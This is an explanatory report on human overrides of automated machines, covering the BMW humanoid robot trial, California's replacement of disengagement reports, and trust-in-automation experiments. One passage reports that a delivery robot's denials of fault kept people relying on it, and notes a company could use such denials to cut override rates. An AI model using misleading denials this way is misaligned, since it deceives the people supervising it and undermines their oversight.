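Figure's announcement lists measures of exposure, including more than 1,250 hours of runtime, 90,000 parts, 30,000 cars and an estimated 200 miles of walking, but not the number of interventions. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reported that the company had not shared data on how well the robots met the three goals. Torka's account for BMW, *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, repeats the hours and parts but also omits the interventions.

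The achieved count therefore appears never to have been published. It probably wasn't zero, because Figure says that "every intervention logged" helped to shape its next robot. Figure also names the forearm as the most common hardware failure, and a robot whose forearm fails during a shift is likely to need a person's help.

Holm (2026), in *The Humanoid Math Still Doesn't Add Up*, wrote that the robots required no human interventions, but neither company's announcement supports this. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* correctly described zero interventions as a goal.

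The choice of denominator would matter here too. Ten interventions would be eight per thousand hours, one per 9,000 parts or one per 3,000 cars.

It is also unclear how the robots spent the 1,250 hours. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, or 700 hours at the required pace. The other 550 hours may include waiting, slower cycles or practice. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the robot practised only outside production hours until some time in March 2025, and that a single robot worked at a time. If the total includes practice, the robots spent fewer than 1,250 hours on the live production line.

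BMW describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday over ten months, which would add up to more than 2,000 hours, not the total of 1,250. Figure also mentions "six months of daily runtime", which fits that total better. At ten hours per shift, 1,250 hours equals 125 full shifts, although the real number may have been different.

Suppose the robots had achieved a perfect record in those 125 shifts. If the true rate is $\lambda$ interventions per shift, the Poisson probability of seeing none is $e^{-125\lambda}$. The highest rate that still gives a perfect record at least a 5% chance satisfies:

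$$e^{-125\lambda} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{3.00}{125} = 0.024$$

A record with no interventions would therefore put the rate below about 0.024 per shift with 95% confidence. That upper bound is equivalent to about one intervention every 42 shifts, or six in a year of 250 shifts. The table gives the 95% upper bounds for other possible intervention counts.

| Interventions in 125 shifts | Observed rate per shift | 95% upper bound per shift | Bound as a frequency |
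|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.024 | One in 42 shifts |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.038 | One in 26 shifts |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.084 | One in 12 shifts |
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.279 | One in 3.6 shifts |

Any of the first three results would be respectable for an early trial, and other manufacturers would have learned far more from seeing it published than they can from the goal. But a factory planning to use 100 robots would need stronger evidence. At a rate of 0.024 per shift, staff would have to help two or three of those robots every shift.

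To show that the rate is below one in 1,000 shifts, Figure would need about 3,000 shifts without an intervention. That would take one robot 12 years, or 100 robots six weeks. The calculation assumes independent events, but the robots would share the same software, so a single fault could affect all of them at once. After a major software update, the earlier shifts might also no longer count.

Neither Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) nor Torka's BMW announcement, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, gives an intervention count for Figure 03 or its predecessor. BMW told Automotive Logistics that it was still validating the application and gathering experience.

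Figure also ran a public endurance test at its own facility, livestreaming Figure 03 robots as they took turns sorting packages. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* reported that the robots occasionally misjudged a grip or dropped a bag. Such mistakes count as interventions only if someone steps in, so robots with a low intervention rate can still make a fair number of errors. Even if nobody had intervened in those 64 hours, the true rate could have been as high as one intervention every 21 hours.

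Figure says its newer software can reset a robot automatically when it gets stuck, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*. This could save staff a lot of work, but it would also lower the count of human resets even if the robots got stuck as often as before, so the company should log automatic resets separately.

### Common events and rare accidents

A factory can measure the rate of common, mild events fairly quickly. It would be convenient if serious injuries were a fixed fraction of them, but different problems have very different chances of hurting someone. If problem $i$ occurs at rate $r_i$ and causes a serious injury with probability $p_i$, the rate of serious injuries is:

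$$r_{serious} = \sum_i r_i p_i$$

A hypothetical fleet of robots has 20 overrides per thousand hours. Nineteen are for misplaced parts, and one in a million of those leads to a serious injury. The other is for a person stepping into a robot's path, which leads to a serious injury one time in a thousand. Over a million hours, misplaced parts would lead to about 0.02 serious injuries on average, and people stepping into a robot's path would lead to one.

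A software update that halves the number of misplaced parts would cut the override rate from 20 to 10.5 but reduce serious injuries by only about 1%. A different update might double how often people step into the path. Serious injuries would double, but the override rate would rise only from 20 to 21, which a manager would probably not notice on a control chart.

Managers can count dangerous overrides separately, but they will have few of them. One such override in 1,000 hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of about 0.03 to 5.6 per 1,000 hours. The probability that each one leads to an injury is even harder to estimate. Some accidents involve no override, because nobody sees the danger or the machine moves too fast for anyone to react.

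Estimating an injury rate by counting injuries takes far more operating hours than a trial can provide. BMW says the Spartanburg pilot confirmed that humanoid robots can "safely perform precise, repetitive work steps". Even if nobody was hurt in the pilot's 1,250 hours, the calculation used for the perfect record would only show that the injury rate was below about 2,400 per million hours. Showing that it was below one per million hours would take three million hours without an injury, or 2,400 trials of the same length.

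In their survey, Kim and colleagues call intervention and recovery figures "operational proxies". These figures can show that a system monitors and repairs its own work, but not that it has reduced physical harm. Kim and colleagues consider measurements of contact, such as force and slipping, closer to direct evidence of safety. In one method they describe, a test run fails if the contact force stays above 30 newtons for three time steps in a row, even if the robot finishes the task. A factory could record forces the same way during ordinary work, and so detect a robot that presses too hard even if nobody ever stops it.

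## Why did California stop collecting disengagement reports?

California has run the longest public trial of an override rate, using cars on ordinary roads rather than factory machines. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how far the cars had driven themselves and how often there was a *disengagement*, usually a takeover by the test driver. The DMV dropped the requirement in rules adopted on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it did so because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

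### Miles per disengagement

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, the old rule in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode that occurred when the car or a person detected a failure of the technology, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For cars without a driver, the rule covered any deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

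Each company compiled its own report, which covered December to November. For every disengagement, the company gave the type of road, described the circumstances in plain language, and stated whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. Readers could use these details to separate operator overrides from assistance requests, but most people looked only at miles per disengagement, which counted both.

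That number soon became a way to rank companies. Waymo, Google's sister company, publicised an improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). In *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, Crowe (2021) called Waymo and its rival Cruise "the leaders in the clubhouse", with 29,944.69 and 28,520.34 miles. By then some companies were questioning the value of the data, although Claims Journal (2020) noted that the public had no other standardised measure of the technology in the United States.

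Cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). This is the last period for which the DMV has published reports. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog singled out three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*.

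| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox drove 94 times as many miles per disengagement as Nuro, too large a gap to be chance. Consumer Watchdog took the gap as evidence that Nuro's cars were not ready to carry Uber's passengers, and noted that Nuro had managed 2,044 miles per disengagement the year before. Nuro's cars may well have been worse, but when the California DMV released the data, it warned with good reason that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

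### Why the figures were not comparable

Companies had to report the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so readers could not calculate, for example, the number of disengagements per mile on city streets.

Suppose two companies test identical cars, which need a takeover once every 50,000 miles on freeways and once every 5,000 miles on city streets. One company does 90% of its testing on freeways and averages about 26,000 miles per disengagement. The other does 90% on city streets and averages about 5,500, so the first company looks almost five times better with the same car.

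Two San Francisco agencies had asked the DMV to fix this. The city's transport agency, the SFMTA (2025), wanted companies to report mileage by county and large city. *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (SFCTA, 2025) asked for mileage by place, type of road and time of day.

Companies also gave their test drivers different instructions. Suppose two companies each test their cars for a million miles, and each company's cars meet 100 difficult situations, of which they would handle 95 without help and crash in the other five. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, and they do so 80 times. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure the car needs help, and they take over ten times. The first company reports 12,500 miles per disengagement and the second reports 100,000, even though the second company's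 drivers leave themselves less time to prevent the five crashes.

Apple (2017), which was then testing cars in California, argued to the DMV that permit holders reported disengagements inconsistently and that the resulting press coverage had confused the public. It wanted companies to leave out takeovers that drivers made at their own discretion, for example because another vehicle seemed to be approaching too fast, and planned takeovers, such as those by drivers trained to steer through roadworks themselves. When the reports came out in February 2019, Robohub called Apple's own number "absolutely ridiculous". That number may have reflected how Apple counted disengagements as much as how its cars drove.

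The old rule left room for such differences. If a driver took over near a wobbling cyclist and the company later concluded that the car would have passed safely, it could argue that safety had not "required" the takeover. The Robot Report observed that each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement. The California DMV now describes the old requirement as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. That is much broader than the rule's wording, so companies could reasonably have disagreed about what they had to report.

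The reports also covered only part of each company's driving. They left out driving on private roads, in other states, and in simulation, as well as driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision. Most importantly, companies did not have to report disengagements once they were operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. A company's most dependable driving could therefore drop out of its figures when it moved from testing to deployment.

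This may explain why Waymo's miles per disengagement fell by about a third between 2020 and 2025, to 19,234, even though it had started carrying paying passengers without a driver in the meantime. The drop probably came from test drivers spending more of their time on new areas, new vehicles and new software, rather than from the cars becoming worse at driving.

A high position in the table also did not mean that a company's cars had no serious faults. Cruise was almost level with Waymo in 2020, but in 2023 one of its driverless cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. The SFCTA cites that accident as proof that serious defects can remain after millions of miles of testing. The accident shows that Cruise's 2020 figure gave no warning of this kind of failure, though not that the figure was wrong. A count of takeovers also omits those that should have happened but didn't, as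 in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018.

### What replaced the reports

The California DMV initially planned to keep disengagement reports. Its April 2025 draft required them for testing and applied a different measure, system failures, only to deployment. Companies objected that takeovers often happened for routine reasons unrelated to safety. The DMV accepted this and extended the system-failure measure to testing in December 2025, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

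The new measure is called a *dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure*. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and watching the road. A relevant failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of that work. During testing with a driver, the company now has to report a takeover only if the driver was responding to such a failure.

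Each report gives the time, the coordinates to within about 11 metres, and a cause from a list that includes software, hardware, weather and the actions of other road users. The California DMV does not mention a field for who or what initiated the takeover. Unless the reporting template includes one, readers will no longer be able to tell an override from an assistance request.

*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV's announcement of the rules, lists system failures and two other new safety measures. One is *vehicle immobilisations*, in which a driverless car gets stuck and a person has to drive it, from inside or remotely. This is fairly similar to an assistance request, although the car may be blocking a street by the time help arrives.

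The other is hard braking, which companies report only during testing. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The report includes the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the gap was closing. Some of these events will resemble envelope interventions, but companies do not have to report whether a separate safety channel or the ordinary driving software applied the brakes.

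Companies must also report their mileage in both testing and deployment. The December draft required them to report system failures monthly during testing and quarterly during deployment, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The DMV gave companies 120 days to set up the new testing reports. That period ended in late August 2026 if counted from the day of adoption, so there is still very little data for judging the new measures.

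### Less noise, but fewer warnings

The strongest argument for the change is that if every takeover lowers a company's place in a public ranking, the company has a reason to tell its test drivers to hold back. A driver who hesitates may hit someone. Under the new rule, a driver can take over because a cyclist looks unsteady without adding to the count.

Under the rule, companies also no longer have to report many events that revealed little about the car, such as a driver taking over at planned roadworks. They must keep reporting two of the new measures, system failures and immobilisations, after they start commercial service, which is when the old reports stopped.

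The main loss is data on takeovers that prevent an accident when nothing has broken. Suppose a car mistakes a fire hose for a shadow and drives towards it, and the test driver steers away. The sensors and computers are working as designed, so the company could argue that there was no malfunction. The old rule covered this event because safe operation required the takeover. The table compares the old and new rules with Apple's proposed definition, which counted only disengagements that prevented a crash or a traffic violation.

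| Takeover by the test driver | Old rule | Apple's proposal | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails, but the car could have continued safely | Counts | Does not count | Counts only if the car could no longer drive reliably |
| A working car is about to drive over a fire hose | Counts | Counts if a crash or violation would have followed | Unclear |
| Another vehicle seems to be approaching too fast | Counts only if safety required it | Does not count | Does not count |
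| The driver takes over at roadworks, as trained | Probably does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

The second row matters most because it covers overrides in which the car gave no sign that it needed help. These overrides can show engineers a mistake that the car's own fault detection missed. The DMV may expect companies to report some of them, since the list of causes includes "actions of other road users", which are not malfunctions in any ordinary sense. But a company could read the rule more narrowly and leave them out.

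Apple's definition would have kept these cases, but it requires someone to judge what would have happened without the takeover. Apple had objected to the same kind of speculation when the DMV proposed that companies describe the incident each disengagement had prevented.

The San Francisco agencies were unconvinced by the new measure. The SFCTA had listed disengagement rates among the minimum measures the DMV should use, along with rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilisations. In a second letter in December, the SFMTA (2025) did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagements, but called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than the old one. It asked to see the reporting templates, which are supposed to define each data item, because the DMV seemed to be sharing them only with manufacturers. Clear definitions in the templates could answer much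 of this criticism, but outsiders can't check them unless the DMV shares them.

Hard-braking reports only partly fill the gap. The SFMTA points out that, apart from freeways, San Francisco has almost no roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, so the city where most of California's automated driving has taken place will probably produce very few reports. A car that brakes from 25 mph to a standstill for a child on a 25 mph street loses about 11 metres per second, nearly four times the threshold, but the company does not have to report it. The DMV chose the 35 mph cutoff to avoid collecting large numbers of harmless stops, and because it considers unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. This reasoning fits rear-end collisions much better than collisions with pedestrians. The SFMTA suggested including any hard braking for a pedestrian or cyclist, which would have covered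 these cases without requiring a report of every stop behind a bus.

Hard braking is also ambiguous, as the SFMTA acknowledges. It may be an excellent response to something unforeseeable or the result of driving too fast towards something obvious. The rule covers only braking in autonomous mode. If the test driver presses the brake pedal and this switches the mode off, the company may not have to report the stop as either hard braking or a system failure.

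The definition of an immobilisation also leaves room for judgement. It applies to a car stuck in an "active travel lane", and the SFMTA asks who decides whether a lane is active. The agency also worries that companies might not count a car waiting for a remote assistant, even for half an hour. Companies must say whether the car interfered with an emergency scene, but San Francisco's police and firefighters doubt that companies can judge this well. They described cars that drove too close to such a scene and then could not move, supposedly because the emergency crews were too close to them.

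The DMV was right that miles per disengagement could not rank companies. Its reasons for no longer collecting reports of precautionary takeovers are weaker, because much of the problem was missing context. It could have required companies to label each takeover as planned, precautionary or caused by a failure, and to report mileage separately for each type of road. That would have meant more work for companies, and journalists might still have reduced the results to one number. But journalists can do the same with system failures and mileage if the DMV publishes both, and the company that defines malfunctions most narrowly would then rank highest.

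The SFCTA had also wanted the DMV to set a failure rate at which a company would lose its permit, but the DMV did not. The DMV can act against an "unreasonable risk", but the rules do not define the term, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. Companies testing ordinary cars need 50,000 miles in each phase before they can move to the next. At Waymo's 2025 rate, that distance would include two or three disengagements, too few for a useful estimate. The SFCTA had asked for at least a million miles.

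### One operator with its own fleet

A warehouse that tracks its own forklifts avoids many of California's difficulties. It can give all its supervisors the same instructions, use one definition of an override and record where each forklift drives. The DMV's decision is therefore no reason for the warehouse to stop counting overrides. The warehouse also has the original logs, not just summaries like those the DMV received, so it can keep the precautionary overrides, label them and replay them later to find out which were justified.

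The incentives are harder to avoid. If managers reward a low override rate, supervisors will hesitate to override the system, even if nobody outside the company sees the figure. If the team that develops the route planner also decides which overrides count as planner failures, it has the same interest in a narrow definition as a car company reporting to the DMV.

The pattern in Waymo's figures could also appear in the warehouse. Suppose its forklifts spend 800 hours a month in easy aisles, with four overrides, and 200 hours in crowded ones, with ten. The overall rate is 14 overrides per thousand hours. If the company then stops supervising the easy aisles because the forklifts do so well there, the overall rate rises to 50, although the forklifts drive exactly as before. Separate rates for the two kinds of aisle would show that the rate in crowded aisles was already 50 before the change.

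A warehouse that buys autonomous forklifts from two suppliers and lets each supplier count its own overrides has the same problem the DMV had with disengagement reports. To compare the two fleets fairly, the warehouse would have to define an override itself, have the same supervisors watch both fleets, and send both through the same aisles.

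## Does overriding a machine mean distrusting it?

Even an accurate log of every override can't show how much a warehouse's supervisors trust the forklifts, because it records only what they did. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied the connection between trust and overriding by having people run simulated machines and rate their trust as they go.

### A simulated milk plant

The best-known experiments use a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant, in which a pump moves raw milk from a vat through a heater. In the version that Jieun Lee (2020) programmed for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, milk heated to between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurised. Cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and can leave the pump on automatic or set its rate by hand, which is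 the laboratory equivalent of an operator override.

John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reported four experiments with a plant of this kind. Lee published the main results with his supervisor, Neville Moray, in 1992 and 1994. Some of the faults were brief and others continued, but both kinds took several trials to have their full effect on trust. According to Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, trust fell after a brief fault and then gradually recovered, though not always completely. During a continuing fault, it fell until the operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

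Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, examined which errors damage trust. They varied the pump and its display separately, which made nine different plants. The pump could deliver exactly the flow requested, a constant amount too much, or a randomly varying amount, and the display could be accurate or wrong in the same two ways. In Jieun Lee's version, the constant error was 10%.

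Operators mostly used automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A small unpredictable error reduced trust more than a large constant one, according to Lee and See, probably because an operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too much by requesting less. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to independent components.

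### Trust minus self-confidence

Two operators may trust the pump equally and still make different choices, because each is comparing it with their own ability to do the job. Lee and Moray therefore asked operators to rate their confidence in manual control as well as their trust in the automatic controllers. In simplified form, their 1994 model was:

$$A_t = \phi A_{t-1} + \beta(T_t - C_t) + b + \varepsilon_t$$

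$A_t$ is the share of trial $t$ that the operator spends in automatic control, $T_t$ is trust and $C_t$ is self-confidence. The constant $b$ is the operator's general preference for automatic or manual control, $\phi$ is the strength of habit from the previous trial, $\beta$ is the weight of the difference between trust and self-confidence, and $\varepsilon_t$ is everything the model leaves out.

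Suppose two operators both give the pump a trust rating of 7 out of 10. One rates her own skill at 9 and the other rates his at 4. Trust minus self-confidence is −2 for her and +3 for him, so the model predicts that she will use manual control more than he does, if they are otherwise alike. If training then raises his self-confidence to 8, he will probably take over more often, although he trusts the pump as much as before.

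The model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. Some of this good fit comes from habit and personal preference, so trust and self-confidence alone explain less than these percentages.

Other experiments support the comparison. Lee and See describe a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where the drivers were confident of finding their own way. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

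Habit also makes the timing of overrides harder to interpret. If $\phi$ is 0.7 and a fault reduces automatic control by 20 percentage points in one trial, the reduction will be 14 points in the next trial, 10 in the third and 7 in the fourth, even if trust recovers immediately. A factory could therefore see extra overrides for days after repairing a machine.

### Repeating the experiments

Jieun Lee repeated the milk-plant experiment twice, each time with 12 Japanese students, and found a weaker connection between trust and use. In the first replication, the correlation between trust in the pump and time in automatic control was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation. In the second, the correlation was 0.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

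These replications are too small to overturn the original result. The first analysis excluded students whose plants had crashed, which left 324 trust ratings from only nine people, and ratings from the same person are not independent. Three used manual control throughout and three used automatic control throughout, so most of the group never changed their behaviour when their trust changed. The replications are still a good reason not to estimate trust from an override count.

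Muir and Moray (1996) also found that new operators' trust in a machine depended mainly on faith in how it would cope with future situations. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) did not reproduce this finding either, as faith was not the best predictor of trust in the replication.

Lee and See suggest why some people always choose the same mode. An operator who leaves the pump on automatic sees the controller work and trusts it more, but one who runs the pump by hand can't see how well the controller would have done and has little chance to regain trust in it. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead to opposite habits. A supervisor who always stops a forklift before a difficult corner could likewise have little chance to regain trust in it.

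### Calibrated trust

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) defines *use* as people voluntarily switching automation on or off, so an override is an ordinary part of using a machine. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, and *disuse* is rejecting automation that would have done the job well. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a task without considering how this will affect the people who work with the machine.

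Lee and See argue that misuse and disuse depend partly on *calibration*, which is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. People are likely to misuse a machine they trust too much and disuse one they trust too little. If a software update makes a forklift worse at detecting pallets, a well-calibrated supervisor will trust it less and probably override it more.

Trust should also vary with how well the machine performs in each situation. Lee and See use *resolution* for how precisely trust varies with capability, and *specificity* for how closely it follows particular functions and moments. Suppose a forklift makes the right decision 99.9% of the time in wide aisles but only 95% of the time at blind corners. A supervisor who trusts it about 98% everywhere may be right on average, but she will watch it too closely in the aisles and not closely enough at the corners.

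### Two operators with the same override rate

In this invented example, two operators each supervise 1,000 decisions by identical machines, and 20 of the decisions are wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overridden | 15 | 5 |
| Right decisions overridden | 30 | 40 |
| **Override rate** | **4.5%** | **4.5%** |
| Share of wrong decisions caught | 75% | 25% |
| Share of right decisions overridden | 3.1% | 4.1% |
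| Share of overrides that were justified | 33% | 11% |

Both override 45 decisions, but A catches three times as many errors as B and overrides fewer correct decisions. A manager who saw only the override rate would think they were equally good.

*Signal detection theory*, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two reasons for such results. It assumes that each decision gives the operator an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong decisions look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, and the operator overrides any decision that looks worse than a certain *threshold*. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong decisions, measured in standard deviations:

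$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The operator overrides a share $H$ of wrong decisions and a share $F$ of right ones. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. The formula assumes that the operator's impressions of wrong decisions and of right decisions both follow this curve and have the same spread.

Operator A has a sensitivity of about 2.5 and operator B about 1.1. Their thresholds are almost the same, at 1.9 and 1.7 standard deviations above the average impression of a right decision. B is about as willing to step in as A, but is much worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones. B may need a better view of the machine or more training, and encouraging B to trust it more would not help.

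Telling B to be more careful would not help much either. To catch 75% of the errors with the same sensitivity, B would have to lower his threshold for overriding so far that he also overrode about 340 correct decisions. His override rate would rise from 4.5% to about 35%.

If a manager told A to halve her override rate, she could raise her threshold. She would then override about 10 right decisions instead of 30, but she would catch only 12 errors instead of 15. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the errors do.

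Costs also explain why someone might override a machine that they trust. Let $p$ be the probability that a decision is wrong, $L$ the loss if nobody corrects it, and $k$ the cost of an unnecessary override. If an override always prevents the loss, it is worthwhile on average when:

$$p > \frac{k}{k + L}$$

If an unnecessary stop costs €10 and a collision costs €990, a supervisor should stop the forklift whenever she thinks the probability of a collision is above 1%. She could be 97% sure that the forklift will pass safely and still be right to stop it. Most of her overrides would then turn out to be unnecessary, although her trust was perfectly calibrated.

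To calculate sensitivity, the site has to find the wrong decisions that nobody overrode. A left 955 decisions alone, and five of them were wrong. A random sample of 100 would contain only half an error on average, so reviewers would have to check most of the 955. Even then, with only 20 errors per operator, the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity are wide, at 51% to 91% for A and 9% to 49% for B.

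### After a visible mistake

Seeing a machine make a mistake can put people off using it, even when it is better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this *algorithm aversion* in a 2015 article of that name. They asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, often their own, and paid them for accuracy. One task was to predict how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

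A supervisor who has seen an autonomous forklift clip a pallet may keep stopping it for weeks, even in places where it drives better than a person. Lee and See cite earlier work suggesting that this reaction is stronger in people who had expected the machine to be perfect.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) later reported that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier result, because people in the 2019 experiments generally had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The preference was also weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise. Both conditions largely apply to an experienced operator deciding whether to override a machine.

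In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. If this also holds in a chemical plant, an operator who keeps trimming a program's temperature settings by half a degree may be willing to use the program only because she can adjust it. Her override count would be high, but she might switch the program off if the plant stopped her from making these adjustments.

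People's stated preferences may also differ from their behavior. In one study that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated aids' help.

### A robot that delivers medicine

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate trust directly from people's choices. Online participants imagined working in a hospital. In each of 60 trials, they either let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control, and then did a counting task. Easy deliveries went to one room and hard ones to several, but the robot succeeded 75% of the time with both.

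The analysis covered 16 people. It treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, that changed after each success, failure or manual delivery. A statistical model estimated how likely people in each state were to let the robot work alone.

| Estimated trust | Easy delivery | Hard delivery |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Low | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Low trust cut the estimated probability of choosing autonomy for a hard delivery from 0.91 to 0.46. People also relied on the robot slightly less for hard deliveries than for easy ones, although it was equally reliable at both.

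A single choice is still weak evidence of trust, especially if the person leaves the robot alone. Suppose high and low trust are equally likely before a hard delivery. By the model's estimates, someone who takes manual control has an 86% chance of being in the low-trust state, but someone who lets the robot proceed has only a 66% chance of being in the high-trust state.

The scoring gave people another reason to take over. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a manual delivery earned 30. With a 75% success rate, autonomy earned an average of 12.5 points, so people who wanted the highest score should have made every delivery by hand. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match manual delivery. Someone who knew the robot's exact success rate and did this calculation would have appeared in the model as having low trust. Judged by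 score alone, the high-trust participants relied on the robot too much, although they may have thought the saved effort was worth the lost points.

Mangalindan and colleagues checked their estimates against the trust ratings people gave after each trial. The two rose together, which supports their interpretation. But they averaged the results over groups of three trials and fitted the curve to medians, so the check is weaker evidence about individual choices.

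The robot's messages also affected the estimates. People with high trust had an 88% chance of keeping the robot after it denied that a failure was its fault, and a 67% chance after it apologised and promised to do better. None of the messages changed its success rate. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denials to deceive people, but a company could use them to lower its override rate without improving its robots.

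Two experiments with physical robots also found that trust can change separately from performance. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on tasks based on construction work. After the robot failed, its sad face and apology restored 44% of the lost trust in a delivery task and 38% in an information-gathering task. Most of the recovery was in ratings of the robot's interaction and communication, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. In a small pilot study, Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that people trusted a robot more when it offered encouragement and help without being asked, although they did not reliably solve its puzzles more accurately.

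### How a laboratory differs from a shift

The milk plant resembles real work in some important ways. Its operators manage a continuous process in which one bad setting affects what happens next. In Jieun Lee's first replication, they also completed an average of almost ten training sessions before the experiment, far more practice than most laboratory studies provide.

In other ways, the experiment is quite unlike an industrial shift. Eight of the nine plants contained an error, and the delivery robot failed once in every four trips, whereas an industrial machine might run for weeks without a serious mistake. The students received a fixed payment for each session, and nobody could get hurt or lose a job. They supervised one plant for about three hours, while the haul-truck controller in Western Australia watched about 25 trucks. They could also choose freely between manual and automatic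 control, which a company might not allow.

In a study that Lee and See describe, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. The experiments are therefore better evidence that trust influences takeovers than of how strongly it will do so at a particular factory. Field studies of process plants and aircraft crews also suggest that trust affects reliance, but they can't control the faults as precisely as experiments can.

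### Reasons that have little to do with trust

A supervisor may override a machine because a rule requires it. If a site's procedure says that a person must drive whenever visitors are in the building, the supervisor will take control of an autonomous forklift even if she thinks it drives better than she does. A new rule of this kind could immediately double the override rate.

Blame can have a similar effect. A supervisor who lets a forklift continue may have to explain a collision, while an unnecessary stop takes only a minute of her time. Her threshold for stopping it will then be lower than is best for the company. Lee and See report an experiment in which people delegated control of a pump either to a machine or to what they believed was another person, and used different criteria for the two, possibly because people feel fully responsible for what a machine does but share the responsibility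 with a human colleague.

Workload can raise or lower the override rate. A busy operator may distrust a machine but have no time to take over. Another may trust it but do a short job by hand because setting up the automatic mode would take longer.

Operators may also take over to practise. Someone who hasn't run a reactor manually for six months might sensibly do so on a quiet afternoon, before an emergency requires it. In one flight simulation that Lee and See describe, taking over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes made people substantially better at detecting the automation's later failures. Other operators take control to find out how the machine responds, even if this temporarily reduces output. A company that treats all these takeovers as distrust may discourage operators from learning how the machine works.

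## What have plants, warehouses and mines learned from operators who took over?

An override in a refinery or chemical plant can last for years, whereas laboratory experiments end after a few hours. These plants run on *control loops*, each of which measures one quantity, such as the level in a tank, compares it with a target and moves a valve to reduce the difference. An operator can switch a loop to manual and set the valve herself, and nothing forces her to switch it back.

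### Loops left in manual

The best-known count comes from Desborough and Miller (2002) of Honeywell, who reported on about 26,000 loops in continuous process plants. They rated 16% as excellent, 16% as acceptable, 22% as fair and 10% as poor. The other 36% were in *open loop*, the usual state of a loop left in manual, so they were not correcting anything. Only half of the loops still working automatically performed acceptably or better.

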